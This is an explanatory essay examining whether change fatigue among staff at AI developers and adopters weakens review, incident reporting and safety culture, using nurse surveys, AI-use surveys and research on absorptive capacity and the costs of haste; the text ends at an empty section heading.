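# Does Organizational Change Fatigue Erode Safety Practice in Fast-Moving AI Deployment?

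## The question and the five claims behind it

Change fatigue is exhaustion and passivity in staff who feel that too much is changing at their workplace. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire called the change fatigue scale. The idea is older than the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), as hospitals, airlines and factories had already gone through mergers, reorganizations and new computer systems. AI has made it topical again because the organizations that build or use AI change their tools, procedures and staffing very quickly, and some of their work can hurt people when it goes wrong.

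The worry is that the pace of change itself wears down the people and routines that keep the work safe, even if nobody intends it. For example, a team might get a new model, a new ticketing system and a new manager in one quarter. Everyone would be tired, and someone might stop reading the test results as closely as before.

A strong rival explanation is production pressure, meaning pressure to deliver faster or cheaper. Organizations also cut safety work because a competitor is about to launch or a customer is waiting, and this pressure affects rested staff as well as tired ones. It may also drive the fast change, in which case constant change and careless work would occur together without either causing the other. The difference matters for choosing a fix, because a company that has worn out its reviewers probably needs fewer changes at once, while a company racing a rival could still skip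 the review even if its reviewers were rested.

### Developers, adopters and safety practice

A developer builds AI models, and an adopter uses them in its own work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a developer. A hospital that uses software to draft discharge letters is an adopter, and so is a bank with a chatbot in its call center. A developer chooses when to release its next model, even if competitors weigh heavily on the choice. An adopter may find out about a change when a vendor replaces the model in a tool that staff have only just got used to. A flaw in a developer's model reaches every customer, while a hospital that stops checking its letters mostly endangers its own patients. One company can be both developer and adopter. Anthropic describes itself as one of the most intensive users of its own technology, according to Montoro (2026) in *Claude escribió más del 90% del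 código de Anthropic en septiembre*, an article on the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing.

"Safety practice" here means review before release, the reporting of incidents, and the shared habits called safety culture.

In review, someone other than the author checks work before it takes effect. For example, a programmer notices that a colleague's change to a payment page would charge some customers twice and sends it back. At an organization adopting AI, the reviewer might be a pharmacist who checks an AI-drafted dosage before it goes to the ward.

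Incident reporting means that staff write down what went wrong, or nearly did, so that others can learn from it. Suppose a nurse sees that a colleague has set an infusion pump to the wrong rate and corrects it before the drug reaches the patient. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The nurse files a report even though nobody would otherwise have known.

Safety culture, which is harder to identify, is what people in an organization treat as normal when safety conflicts with speed or cost. For example, an engineer might tell a launch meeting that one test run has not finished. In one company, the manager moves the launch to Monday and goes on to the next item. In another, everyone goes quiet, and someone asks whether the test is really necessary.

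On most days this work has no visible result. The reviewer finds no fault, and the report describes a harm that never happened. But everyone can see the time it takes, so the work is easy for busy people to drop.

### How fast the work is changing

Montoro reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and that the company's average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024. Claude's share had been above 80% in May, up from single digits around the release of the coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026).

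A hypothetical calculation shows why this bears on safety. If reading one engineer's daily output took a colleague 20 minutes in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take 15 hours. Reviewers would have to read faster, read less, or hand some of the reading to a machine. The last is already happening. Anthropic's filing lists code review, automated evaluations and safety audits among the jobs in which Claude takes part, so some of the checking has grown along with the writing. The filing also does not specify whether a "contribution" is a line, an edit or a bundle of edits, and 45 times the code surely does not mean 45 times the decisions for a reviewer. Still, *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) reports that Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code and Cowork teams at Anthropic, said in June 2026, "Coding is no longer the bottleneck." If so, something else limits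 the speed of the work, and human review is an obvious candidate.

The tools are changing as fast as the volume of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that rate of doubling, an organization that rewrites its rules for AI use every January would each time be writing them for tools that can take on tasks about ten times as long as the year before.

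By this definition, a model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so someone has to tell the good results from the bad on work that would have taken a skilled person several days. Checking is often quicker than doing the work, but not always, and the person who checks doesn't get the days of practice that doing it would have given.

Adopters are moving too, though from a much lower start. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports from a Goldman Sachs analysis that the latest share is 25.0%, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The overall share was 17.3% in November 2025. Health care rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over roughly the same months, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by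 the consultancy Kent Applied. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that the share among firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. Actual use is also 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had forecast six months earlier. The gap is small, but it bears directly on the worry, since a firm that adopts a tool sooner than it planned has probably had less time to prepare for it.

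Adopting AI often changes little within a business. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. That is far above the Census share, probably in part because the Census survey includes a great many firms with fewer than five employees. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the last six months, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

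The typical adopter in 2026 seems to be a workplace where a few people use an AI tool for part of the week. Some teams will face more change than that, such as customer service staff whose company has just installed a chatbot. The argument that the pace of AI is exhausting whole workforces is stronger for AI developers and the most heavily exposed adopters than for the economy as a whole.

### The five claims

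The worry sounds like a single idea. It consists of five claims, each of which could be wrong.

1. Change outruns what the organization can absorb. Every organization has some absorptive capacity, an ability to recognize useful new knowledge, take it in and apply it. It also carries a change load, the number, size and overlap of the changes that a group must take in over a period. When the load exceeds what the organization can absorb, the organization is in a state of change saturation.
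2. That exhausts staff. People who live with saturation develop change fatigue.
3. Exhausted staff cut safety work. They skim reviews, leave near misses unreported and stop raising awkward questions.
4. Cuts that go unpunished become the standard. "Unpunished" refers to events as much as to managers: no accident follows, so people come to see the shortcut as acceptable. Sociologists call this normalization of deviance.
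5. The result is systematic decline and not scattered lapses. Safety practice gets worse across the organization and keeps getting worse.

Five claims can each be believable and still be unlikely to all be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The claims are surely not independent, and the 80% figure is arbitrary, so the 33% is an illustration rather than an estimate. It also covers only this one route to decline, and safety practice could erode in other ways.

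The fourth claim, about unpunished cuts, could be true even if the second claim, about exhaustion, were false. A rested deployment team that likes its work might have a rule that two people must approve every release. One day the second approver is on a plane and a customer is waiting, so the team releases with one approval, and nothing breaks. A month later one approval is the habit for small changes, and by the summer a new colleague learns it as the rule. The standard has drifted even though nobody was tired at any point. Evidence that standards drift is therefore not evidence of fatigue, and a survey that found no fatigue would not show that standards were holding.

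Fatigue could also be common and do little harm to safety. Tired people may follow a checklist more closely, because it saves them from thinking, and cut back instead on optional training or helping colleagues. Some leave their jobs. Saturation can happen without exhausting anyone. Unreviewed changes can pile up even when reviewers work normal hours. That is dangerous, but it isn't caused by fatigue, and it calls for more reviewers or fewer changes.

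The fifth claim is that the decline is systematic, and testing it requires measurements over time. If a team skips 2% of its required reviews every month, in no particular pattern, those are scattered lapses, which every organization has. If the share rises from 2% in January to 6% in June and 15% in December, and the skipped reviews are always for the same kind of change, the decline is systematic. Someone who counted skipped reviews only in December would find 15% but could not tell whether the figure was rising, falling or steady.

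### What different kinds of evidence can prove

Most of what researchers know about fatigue, safety and change comes from one-time surveys, randomized trials, natural experiments and accident inquiries, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

In a one-time survey, researchers ask people about several things at once, such as how tired of change they feel and how often they skip a check. Researchers can then see whether the two go together, but not which came first. Tired nurses may skip checks, skipped checks may cause mistakes that tire the nurses who clean up after them, or an understaffed ward may produce both. Another problem is that the same person answers both questions, and someone having a bad week may give gloomy answers to everything.

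In a similar comparison, the workplace analytics company ActivTrak found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more per day than people who do not. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites this finding as a sign that AI creates extra work for companies. It may, but people with long hours and too much to do also have the most reason to try an AI tool, and the comparison alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

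Repeating a survey helps establish the order of events, provided that the questions stay the same. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and the share that said yes climbed from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. When the Bureau began asking about any business function, the share jumped to about 18%, as Tabarrok notes. A reader who missed the change of wording would mistake a jump that came mostly from the new question for a burst of adoption. Since October 19, 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, to comply with an executive order, and the new wording may disturb the series again.

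A natural experiment gets closer to cause and effect. An outside event changes conditions for some groups but not for similar ones, for reasons unrelated to their safety records. Imagine that a health authority replaces the records system in half its hospitals this year and in the rest next year, in alphabetical order. Medication errors rise from 10 to 16 per thousand patients in the first half, and from 10 to 12 in the hospitals still waiting. The estimated effect of the new system is the difference between the two rises, (16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4 errors per thousand patients. The subtraction removes the influence of anything that affected all the hospitals equally, such as a bad flu season. The estimate is valid only if errors would have risen equally in both halves without the new system, which researchers can make plausible but cannot prove. Even a valid estimate would not show whether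 staff made the extra errors because they were fatigued or because they had trouble using the new system.

In a randomized trial, researchers assign participants to conditions at random. They might give some reviewers large batches of code and others small ones, plant the same faults in each batch, and count how many faults each group finds. Random assignment spreads careful and careless reviewers evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences that statisticians can allow for, so a clear difference in results comes from the condition. No other method is as good at showing cause. However, trials are usually short, and their tasks are often artificial. Researchers can find out in an afternoon whether reviewers miss more faults when they have more code to read. They cannot easily randomize whole companies for five years to see whose standards decline, and no ethics board would let them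 exhaust a flight crew to study the effects.

The claims about unpunished cuts and systematic decline concern slow changes inside real organizations, and an accident inquiry can be the richest source on these. Investigators collect memos, minutes and testimony and reconstruct who knew what, and when. The inquiries into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger are the best-known case. An inquiry can establish that a shortcut became normal in one place and trace how. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens, because investigators arrive only after a disaster, and other organizations may have taken the same shortcut for years without an accident to prompt an inquiry. Investigators also know the outcome, so a warning that looked like just another routine memo at the time can look unmistakable afterwards.

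## Change fatigue and what it predicts about safety work

The standard measure of change fatigue is a six-statement questionnaire that Bernerth, Walker and Harris published in 2011. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), so totals run from 6 to 42. A student course page, *Recognizing & Measuring Change Fatigue*, gives the wording. The statements cover whether the employer starts too many change initiatives, respondents are tired of all the changes, the amount of change is overwhelming, they have to change too many things, someone is always asking them to change something, and they want some stability before the next change.

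Only one of these statements mentions being tired. Three are about how much is changing, and a rested person could agree with the one about stability. A nurse who likes her job and sleeps well but thinks her hospital launches too many projects might give a 6 to each of those four statements and a 2 to each of the two about being tired and overwhelmed. Her total would be 28, higher than the average in either of the large Chinese nurse surveys described below.

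In practice, few people seem to answer so selectively. Answers to the six statements rise and fall together, with reliability coefficients between 0.84 and 0.96 in these surveys, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The scale therefore measures a single attitude, but it is hard to tell how much of it is exhaustion and how much is annoyance with management.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept Analysis of Change Fatigue Among Nurses*, reviewed 29 papers and identified four defining features: exposure to constant change, exhaustion, a reduced sense of influence over events, and passive acceptance. The six statements cover the exposure and some of the exhaustion but not the passive acceptance, which might matter most for safety because a passive nurse no longer objects when a new procedure looks dangerous.

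### Burnout, resistance, overload and lack of sleep

Burnout is a broader condition than change fatigue. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ experiences of change fatigue during healthcare reforms*, trace burnout to stress that builds up over a long time from routine work, and change fatigue to change that comes faster than a person can adapt. A nurse on a ward where nothing has changed for ten years can therefore have burnout but not change fatigue.

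People who resist a change object to it, whereas people with change fatigue mostly go along, an attitude Cao and colleagues describe as a silent form of dissent. The difference matters for safety because a pharmacist who argues that new dosing software is dangerous is doing safety work. *Identifying Change Fatigue in Teams* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025), which is based on Joseph Drasin and Tacy Holliday's model of staff energy and commitment, warns managers against treating exhausted teams as unwilling, because persuasion does not help people who have run out of energy. It also distinguishes change fatigue from overload, a temporary excess of tasks. A ward in a bad flu season is overloaded even if its procedures have not changed since last year, and the overload ends with the season.

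Aviation rules already cover fatigue from lack of sleep, through limits on duty hours and attention to the body clock. A few good nights should repair most of that fatigue, while change fatigue can outlast a holiday, but the two are harder to separate in survey data. In *Determining the Relationship Between Change Fatigue and Innovation Climate Among Nurses*, Uslu, Hancioğlu Başköy and colleagues (2026) gave the scale to 186 nurses in Istanbul, with answers from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 7. Shift nurses averaged 3.00 per statement and day nurses 2.66, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income, years at the institution and how supportive of new ideas the workplace felt. Shift workers may face more change, but it seems at least as likely that people who sleep badly find any change more tiresome. Change fatigue could also worsen sleep, as one of the 17 nurses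 whom Wang and colleagues interviewed described lying awake with anxiety before the next day's work.

### Does frequent change exhaust people?

Cox, Gallegos and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the nomological network of change fatigue*, tested the link between the frequency of change and fatigue in two one-time surveys. In one, people whose organizations were going through more change reported more change fatigue, and more fatigued people reported more strain and burnout, less engagement and a stronger intention to quit. In the other, fatigue was associated with worse teamwork and performance, and lower job satisfaction and weaker commitment to the employer statistically mediated this association.

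The link between frequent change and fatigue is partly built into the scale, because a person who thinks too much is changing will agree with several of the six statements for that reason alone. The links between fatigue and both strain and quitting are more informative, since none of the statements mention either.

In *Latent profile analysis of change fatigue among clinical nurses* (2026), Xiangwen You, Ma and colleagues surveyed 2,482 nurses at 13 public hospitals in Ningxia, in northwestern China, between February and May 2025. They used the nurses' answers to sort them into low-, moderate- and high-fatigue groups, with average total scores of about 13, 27 and 38. Of the 678 nurses who reported frequent or continuous organizational change, 43% were in the high-fatigue group, compared with 24% of the others. After adjustment for length of service, pay and type of hospital, those 678 nurses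 had about five times the others' odds of being in the high group rather than the low one.

Five times the odds may reflect a strong effect, but 434 of the 724 nurses in the high-fatigue group (60%) reported no frequent change. Perhaps a few badly run changes are enough to exhaust people, or the nurses disagreed about what "frequent" means, or the scale picks up general unhappiness with the hospital. Nurses at the highest grade of hospital were less likely to be in the high-fatigue group. The researchers attributed this to better training and communication during changes, but they measured neither.

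Cao and colleagues make a similar point with invented cases. Their "Mrs. Z" goes through a staffing restructure, new research projects and new specialties without any change fatigue, because her unit has prepared well and she thinks the changes are worthwhile. If real nurses resemble her, the number of changes is a poor guide to how tired a team is.

Outside hospitals, the samples are larger but the questions are cruder. *Organizational change* (Backhaus, Lohmann-Haislah and colleagues, 2024) used three German surveys, from 2006, 2012 and 2018, with 53,295 employees in all. The surveys covered new computer programs, changed products or services, downsizing and restructuring. Tiredness was about 1.3 times as common among employees who had seen at least one of these changes at work in the previous two years as among those who had seen none. Employees who had been through downsizing were 1.55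 times as likely as others to report often working to the limits of their ability, while the figure for new computer programs was only 1.11. A new tool may therefore do much less harm on its own than when it arrives with job cuts, as it does at some companies adopting AI.

The German surveys sampled different people each time, so they cannot show whether tiredness followed the change. In *The Effect of Organizational Changes on the Psychosocial Work Environment*, the Norwegian researchers Fløvik, Knardahl and Christensen (2019) surveyed 12,652 employees at 66 organizations, and 8,965 of them responded again two years later. The survey covered restructuring, downsizing, layoffs, partial closure and partial outsourcing, along with 11 features of working life such as job demands, control over one's work and support from managers. Many effects of a single change had faded after more than two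 years. But employees who reported change in both rounds differed from those with no change on all 11 features, and these differences were the most pronounced.

That is the best evidence here that repeated change has an effect that a single change does not. But it is evidence about working conditions rather than fatigue, which the researchers did not measure in this analysis, and their five changes did not include new software. Almost three in ten of the original respondents were also missing from the second round, and they may have included some of the most exhausted.

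The claim that change exhausts staff is therefore probably true in a limited form. Repeated change makes work harder, and in several countries and occupations, people who report a lot of change also report more tiredness. It is still unclear how much of that tiredness the change causes. Bernerth and colleagues asked in 2011 for research that tracked fatigue from the first change through each later one, but most nurse surveys since then have measured it only once.

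### Preventive care in three Xinjiang hospitals

Most studies of change fatigue look only at morale, engagement or plans to quit. *Perceived Organizational Support and Nurses’ Pressure Injury Care Behaviors* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2026) examines a specific safety task, the prevention of pressure injuries, or bedsores. These wounds form when a patient lies in one position for too long. Nurses prevent them by assessing each patient's risk, inspecting the skin, turning the patient and applying protective dressings.

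Between November 2025 and June 2026, the researchers handed out 540 questionnaires at three large hospitals in Xinjiang, in western China, and got 524 usable ones back. They chose the nurses deliberately, not at random. The questionnaires covered support from the hospital, confidence in managing pressure injuries, change fatigue and preventive care. The nurses averaged 57.53 for preventive care, on a scale from 14 to 70, and 27.12 for change fatigue.

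Nurses with more change fatigue reported worse care, with a correlation of −0.65 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They also felt less supported and less confident, and both of these were associated with worse care. With support and confidence held constant, each extra point of change fatigue was associated with an estimated 0.176 points less on the care questionnaire.

A typical difference in change fatigue between nurses (one standard deviation, or 10.26 points) goes with a difference in care of about 1.8 points (0.176 × 10.26) on a scale with a 56-point range. Answering one step lower on two of the 14 items would lower a nurse's care score by about as much. The same calculation gives about 3.7 points for support (0.280 × 13.35) and 4.5 for confidence (0.448 × 9.97), both at least twice the difference for change fatigue.

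The study's main hypothesis was that support builds confidence, confidence protects against change fatigue, and less fatigue leads to better care. The product of these three links is 0.441 × (−0.275) × (−0.176), or about 0.021 points of care for each point of support. That is about 4% of the total association between support and care, which is 0.540. Adding the route by which support reduces fatigue directly raises the share that passes through fatigue to about 12%. The researchers' confidence interval for the effect excludes zero, but most of the association between support and care does not pass through fatigue.

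Even 1.8 points may be an overestimate, because the nurses rated their own work. A worn-out nurse may turn her patients as often as anyone else and still feel that she is failing them. Hospital records of pressure injuries, or an observer on the ward, would have helped to distinguish worse care from harsher self-ratings, but the study used neither. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a single tendency, such as gloominess, could explain all the answers, and concluded that it could not. But such checks detect only a bias strong enough to dominate the whole questionnaire, and a weaker one could still produce a difference of 1.8 points. The answers about support were also suspiciously uniform, with a reliability coefficient of 0.993, a figure the researchers themselves say to treat with caution. It could mean that many respondents ticked the same box all the way down the page.

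The order of events is also unknown. A ward with many pressure injuries may get new protocols, extra forms and an audit, and its nurses may then tire of the changes. In that case poor care would have led to the fatigue.

The comparison between hospitals raises another problem. Nurses at one of the three, which the researchers call Hospital B, scored worst on everything.

| Average score | Hospital B | The other two hospitals |
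|---|---|---|
| Change fatigue (6–42) | 33.29 | 24.82 and 23.43 |
| Support from the hospital (13–65) | 37.16 | 52.15 and 53.45 |
| Confidence (10–50) | 27.21 | 39.05 and 40.34 |
| Preventive care (14–70) | 48.11 | 61.17 and 63.01 |

Change fatigue was at most a small part of what was wrong at Hospital B. Its nurses scored 8.5 to 9.9 points higher on fatigue than nurses elsewhere. If each point of fatigue lowers the care score by 0.176 points, that would explain a gap in care of 1.5 to 1.7 points, but the actual gap was 13 to 15. Understaffing or bad management could have both raised fatigue and lowered the other three scores, but the study measured neither.

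When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for hospital, years of service and experience with pressure injuries, the standardized effect of fatigue on care fell from −0.187 to −0.163. After adjustment, one standard deviation more fatigue was associated with a care score roughly 1.6 points lower, instead of 1.8. The link therefore exists among nurses in the same hospital and isn't only due to differences between the three hospitals, although a badly run ward could cause both more fatigue and worse care.

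### Other signs of mistakes and neglected work

Ordinary tiredness is a useful comparison because its effect on care is much easier to believe. *Association Between Missed Nursing Care and Nurse Fatigue*, another one-time survey, reports that nurses who recovered better between shifts missed fewer care tasks, but the correlation was only −0.12, which means recovery explained about 1.4% of the variation in missed care. If recovery explains so little in a survey of this kind, a small effect of change fatigue is unsurprising. Both surveys may also undercount missed care, since nurses can forget missed tasks or prefer not to mention them.

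In the EDUCAUSE Review survey, 58 eligible managers of higher education teams rated their team's change fatigue and how often they saw nine warning signs. Errors and oversights were among the five signs with a statistically significant link to fatigue, and breakdown of collaboration had the strongest link. However, the respondents were volunteers, and a manager who already believes the team is exhausted will probably notice more of its mistakes.

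Wang and colleagues' interviews with nurses at three hospitals in Guangdong show what cutting back might look like on a ward. One nurse said of routine work that "everyone shirks and passes the buck, avoiding work as much as possible." Another described a reform that cut the time for an operation from more than 40 minutes to 20. The shirking fits change fatigue, but the shortened operation is production pressure and would be dangerous even for a fully rested team. Wang and colleagues classify both as change fatigue, as the nurses may well have done.

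Two studies of employees in general suggest that change fatigue does harm mainly by worsening people's attitude to the organization. In Cox and colleagues' second survey, fatigue was linked to performance through satisfaction and commitment. In *Antecedents and outcome of employee change fatigue and change cynicism*, a survey of 320 people at various organizations, fatigue affected whether changes succeeded only indirectly, through cynicism about change. If fatigue affects safety work in the same way, extra days off may do little to help, because rest does not make people trust the next announcement. The Ningxia team also found, in *The Mediating Role of Organizational Silence* (2026), that more fatigued nurses keep more of their concerns to themselves, which is relevant to incident reporting.

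The Ningxia survey of 2,482 nurses gives another reason to doubt the 1.8-point figure, which treats each extra point of fatigue as equally harmful. Work engagement, on a scale from 0 to 54, averaged 50.8 in the low-fatigue group, 43.1 in the moderate group and 42.4 in the high group, so nearly the whole drop came between low and moderate fatigue. If preventive care follows the same pattern, reducing nurses' fatigue from high to moderate would improve it very little, while keeping fatigue low would help more than the 1.8-point figure suggests.

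Aviation has long measured human error, but it has no data yet on how change fatigue affects safety. A 2026 conceptual paper in an aviation journal links change load to loss of vigilance and weaker adherence to procedures, and recommends adding change fatigue to airlines' fatigue management systems. The paper offers three propositions for others to test and presents no data.

The claim that exhausted staff cut back on safety work therefore remains plausible but unproven. The Xinjiang study is the only one of these to quantify the link between change fatigue and a defined safety task, and the link is small even before allowing for doubts about self-reports and timing. The evidence does not rule out a larger effect in some places, such as a team that was already understaffed.

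### Strain among people who use AI

Evidence from workplaces that use AI is newer and mostly about the strain of working with the tools rather than of constantly changing them. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business, and Aruna Ranganathan, a professor there, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. The fieldwork ran from April to December 2025, according to heise online's *Study*, a news report that describes the research as still in progress. Ye was regularly on site, watched people work, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews.

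Employees worked faster and took on more, often without being asked. Ye described the pattern in an interview with Laura Counts, published by the university. People did tasks that had belonged to someone else. They sent prompts during lunch or in the evening, filling what had been breaks with work, and kept several jobs going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. Many enjoyed it at the time, but when they looked back over a longer period, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off.

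These employees were enthusiastic and overdid it, which is almost the opposite of change fatigue as Cao and colleagues define it, where employees passively accept a change that management imposed. Ye warned that expectations can then rise until the extra effort becomes normal, which is close to production pressure. She also warned that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgment and increase errors. That is a prediction, since the researchers did not report measuring errors. Their study covers one company and has no comparison group without AI, and Counts names no funder.

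*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey that did collect reports of errors. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. The researchers came from BCG and the University of California, Riverside (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). BCG earns money by advising companies on AI (The Decoder, *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*). The firm therefore has an interest in making the problem look real and solvable, though the finding that AI exhausts some workers does little to promote AI.

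Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity." This includes anyone who had experienced it even once. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue, rather than a deadline or poor sleep. The rate was 26% in marketing and 6% in legal departments, according to The Decoder, and 18% in software engineering, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

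According to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026), respondents who answered yes reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major errors than those who answered no. These figures are self-reported. Even if all 1,488 respondents had used AI, the 14% who answered yes would be only about 208 people, and major errors are presumably rare, so the 39% may depend on a small number of incidents. Someone who has just made a serious mistake with an AI tool is also more likely to remember feeling overwhelmed by it.

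The figures on oversight matter more for safety because overseeing AI is a form of review. Workers whose jobs demanded a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to The Decoder. Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks, however, had burnout scores 15% lower. Gabriella Kellerman, one of the BCG researchers, told UNLEASH that the people with "brain fry" did not have burnout, so a company that surveys staff only for burnout would miss them.

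Managers may miss the signs of change fatigue. Only about 9% of people in management and leadership reported it, according to ITPro. In the EDUCAUSE Review survey, 10 of 24 managers and supervisors rated their team's change fatigue as high, but only 1 of 7 senior executives did. Seven executives are too few to prove anything, but the two surveys are consistent, and senior people usually set the pace of change.

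Neither the Berkeley study nor the BCG survey, as published, links strain to the number of changes in a workplace. An engineer who supervises six AI agents may be exhausted even if the agents and the rules for using them have not changed all year. A freeze on new tools would do little to help that engineer, who would still have six agents to watch.

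## Absorptive capacity and change saturation: how much change an organization can take in

A change fatigue score measures how staff feel about change, not how much change their organization can absorb. The first of the five claims, that change comes faster than an organization can absorb it, therefore needs separate evidence. Most research on the subject goes back to *Absorptive Capacity*, in which Cohen and Levinthal (1990) tried to explain why some companies make better use of outside inventions than others. They argued that a firm's capacity to absorb commercially useful outside information depends mostly on what it already knows about related subjects.

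### Why new knowledge depends on old knowledge

People remember new facts by linking them to concepts they already have, so someone who knows a field well learns new things in it more easily. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Similarly, a hospital pharmacy with ten years' experience of dosing software will probably learn an AI dosing assistant faster than one that still uses paper charts, because its staff already know what an alert is and which alerts to distrust.

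An organization's absorptive capacity depends on what its employees know and on how well knowledge gets from the person who finds it to the person who can use it. Many companies rely on a gatekeeper for this, such as an engineer who follows the AI news and explains it to everyone else. Cohen and Levinthal think gatekeepers work poorly when technology changes fast and unpredictably, because nobody can tell in advance which department will need a given discovery. The other staff also need enough background to follow the explanation, so having one AI expert is not enough to make a hospital competent with AI.

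Absorptive capacity builds up over time, as each year's learning makes the next year's easier. Cohen and Levinthal describe the reverse as "lockout," in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, partly because it can no longer tell which developments matter. This is a problem for safety too, because a hospital that understands little about a diagnostic model is unlikely to know which tests to ask the vendor for.

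A firm cannot simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring people, engaging consultants or taking over another company, because much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm and people learn it only by working there. For example, chatbot specialists newly hired by a bank would know how chatbots usually fail, but not which customers call about missed mortgage payments or who at the bank has the authority to switch the chatbot off.

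Zahra and George (2002), in a review article also called *Absorptive capacity*, distinguish potential capacity, the ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, from realized capacity, the ability to transform and exploit it. A hospital where every doctor has taken the AI course but none has changed how they read scans has potential capacity but little realized capacity. Training attendance is therefore weak evidence that an organization has absorbed a change.

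This theory is about innovation. Cohen and Levinthal tested it on companies' research spending, which the theory predicts will depend on how much there is to learn in an industry and how hard it is to learn. A later review, *A thematic analysis and critical assessment of absorptive capacity*, sorted 189 papers into seven themes. The themes include innovation, knowledge transfers and alliances between firms, but not safety.

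### What haste costs

Even an organization with plenty of prior knowledge needs time to learn. Dierickx and Cool (1989) coined the term "time compression diseconomies" in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* for the loss of efficiency that comes from doing something faster. In their example, students on a one-year business degree may learn less than students on a two-year degree, even if every input except time is doubled. Similarly, a company that spends a given amount on research each year gains more know-how than one that spends twice as much per year for half as long.

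The underlying principle is diminishing returns. Suppose that what a team learns in a month grows with the square root of the hours it spends on training. At 9 hours a month, it learns 3 units a month, or 36 units a year from 108 hours. To learn the same 36 units in six months, it would need to learn 6 units a month, which takes 36 hours a month, for a total of 216 hours, twice as many as before. The square root is only an illustration, and Dierickx and Cool note that many kinds of asset do not behave this way.

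Vermeulen and Barkema (2002), in *Pace, Rhythm, and Scope*, measured the cost of haste in real companies. They followed 22 Dutch firms from 1967 to 1992 as the firms expanded abroad, with 741 expansions in all, and compared the pace of expansion with return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything the firm owns. On average, each foreign subsidiary added 0.108 percentage points to the return. When they allowed for speed, the estimated gain became 0.412 × n − 0.108 × n × s, where n is the number of subsidiaries and s is the average number opened per year. For ten subsidiaries, the formula gives these results:

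| Time taken to open ten subsidiaries | Subsidiaries per year | Estimated change in return on assets (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.5 | +3.58 |
| 10 years | 1 | +3.04 |
| 5 years | 2 | +1.96 |
| 2 years | 5 | −1.28 |

The firms' average return was about 7%, so these are large differences. But a slow firm has fewer subsidiaries to profit from. After ten years, a firm that opens two a year has 20 subsidiaries and gains 3.92 points, while a firm that opens one every two years has five and gains 1.79. By this formula, the most profitable speed is about 1.9 subsidiaries a year, and expansion starts to lose money at about 3.8. The firms in the sample averaged 0.94.

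The typical firm was thus expanding at about half the most profitable speed. Vermeulen and Barkema concluded that most of the firms they studied had not overstrained themselves. But the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, so it may leave out firms that grew recklessly and went bankrupt.

Rhythm mattered as well as speed. Subsidiaries added less profit at firms that opened them in bursts followed by years of inactivity than at firms that opened them at a steady rate. Vermeulen and Barkema's explanation is that managers are overloaded during a burst and then, during the pause, forget what they learned. In their full model, a one-standard-deviation difference changes the gain from ten subsidiaries by about 0.3 points for regularity and about 0.5 for speed. The result for rhythm was weaker when they measured profit as return on equity.

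Subsidiaries also added less profit when a firm spread them over many countries or lines of business. If the same holds for software, five new features in a familiar tool would be easier to absorb than five unrelated tools, and counting the changes would not show that difference.

The study is good evidence that haste lowers profits, since it followed the same firms for 26 years and compared each one with itself. It is weaker evidence about why, because Vermeulen and Barkema inferred absorptive capacity from the pattern of profits rather than measuring it, and a firm in a hurry may also earn less because it overpays for the companies it buys. Profit is also a poor guide to safety, as a firm can make money for years while its maintenance gets worse.

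### Change saturation and its measures

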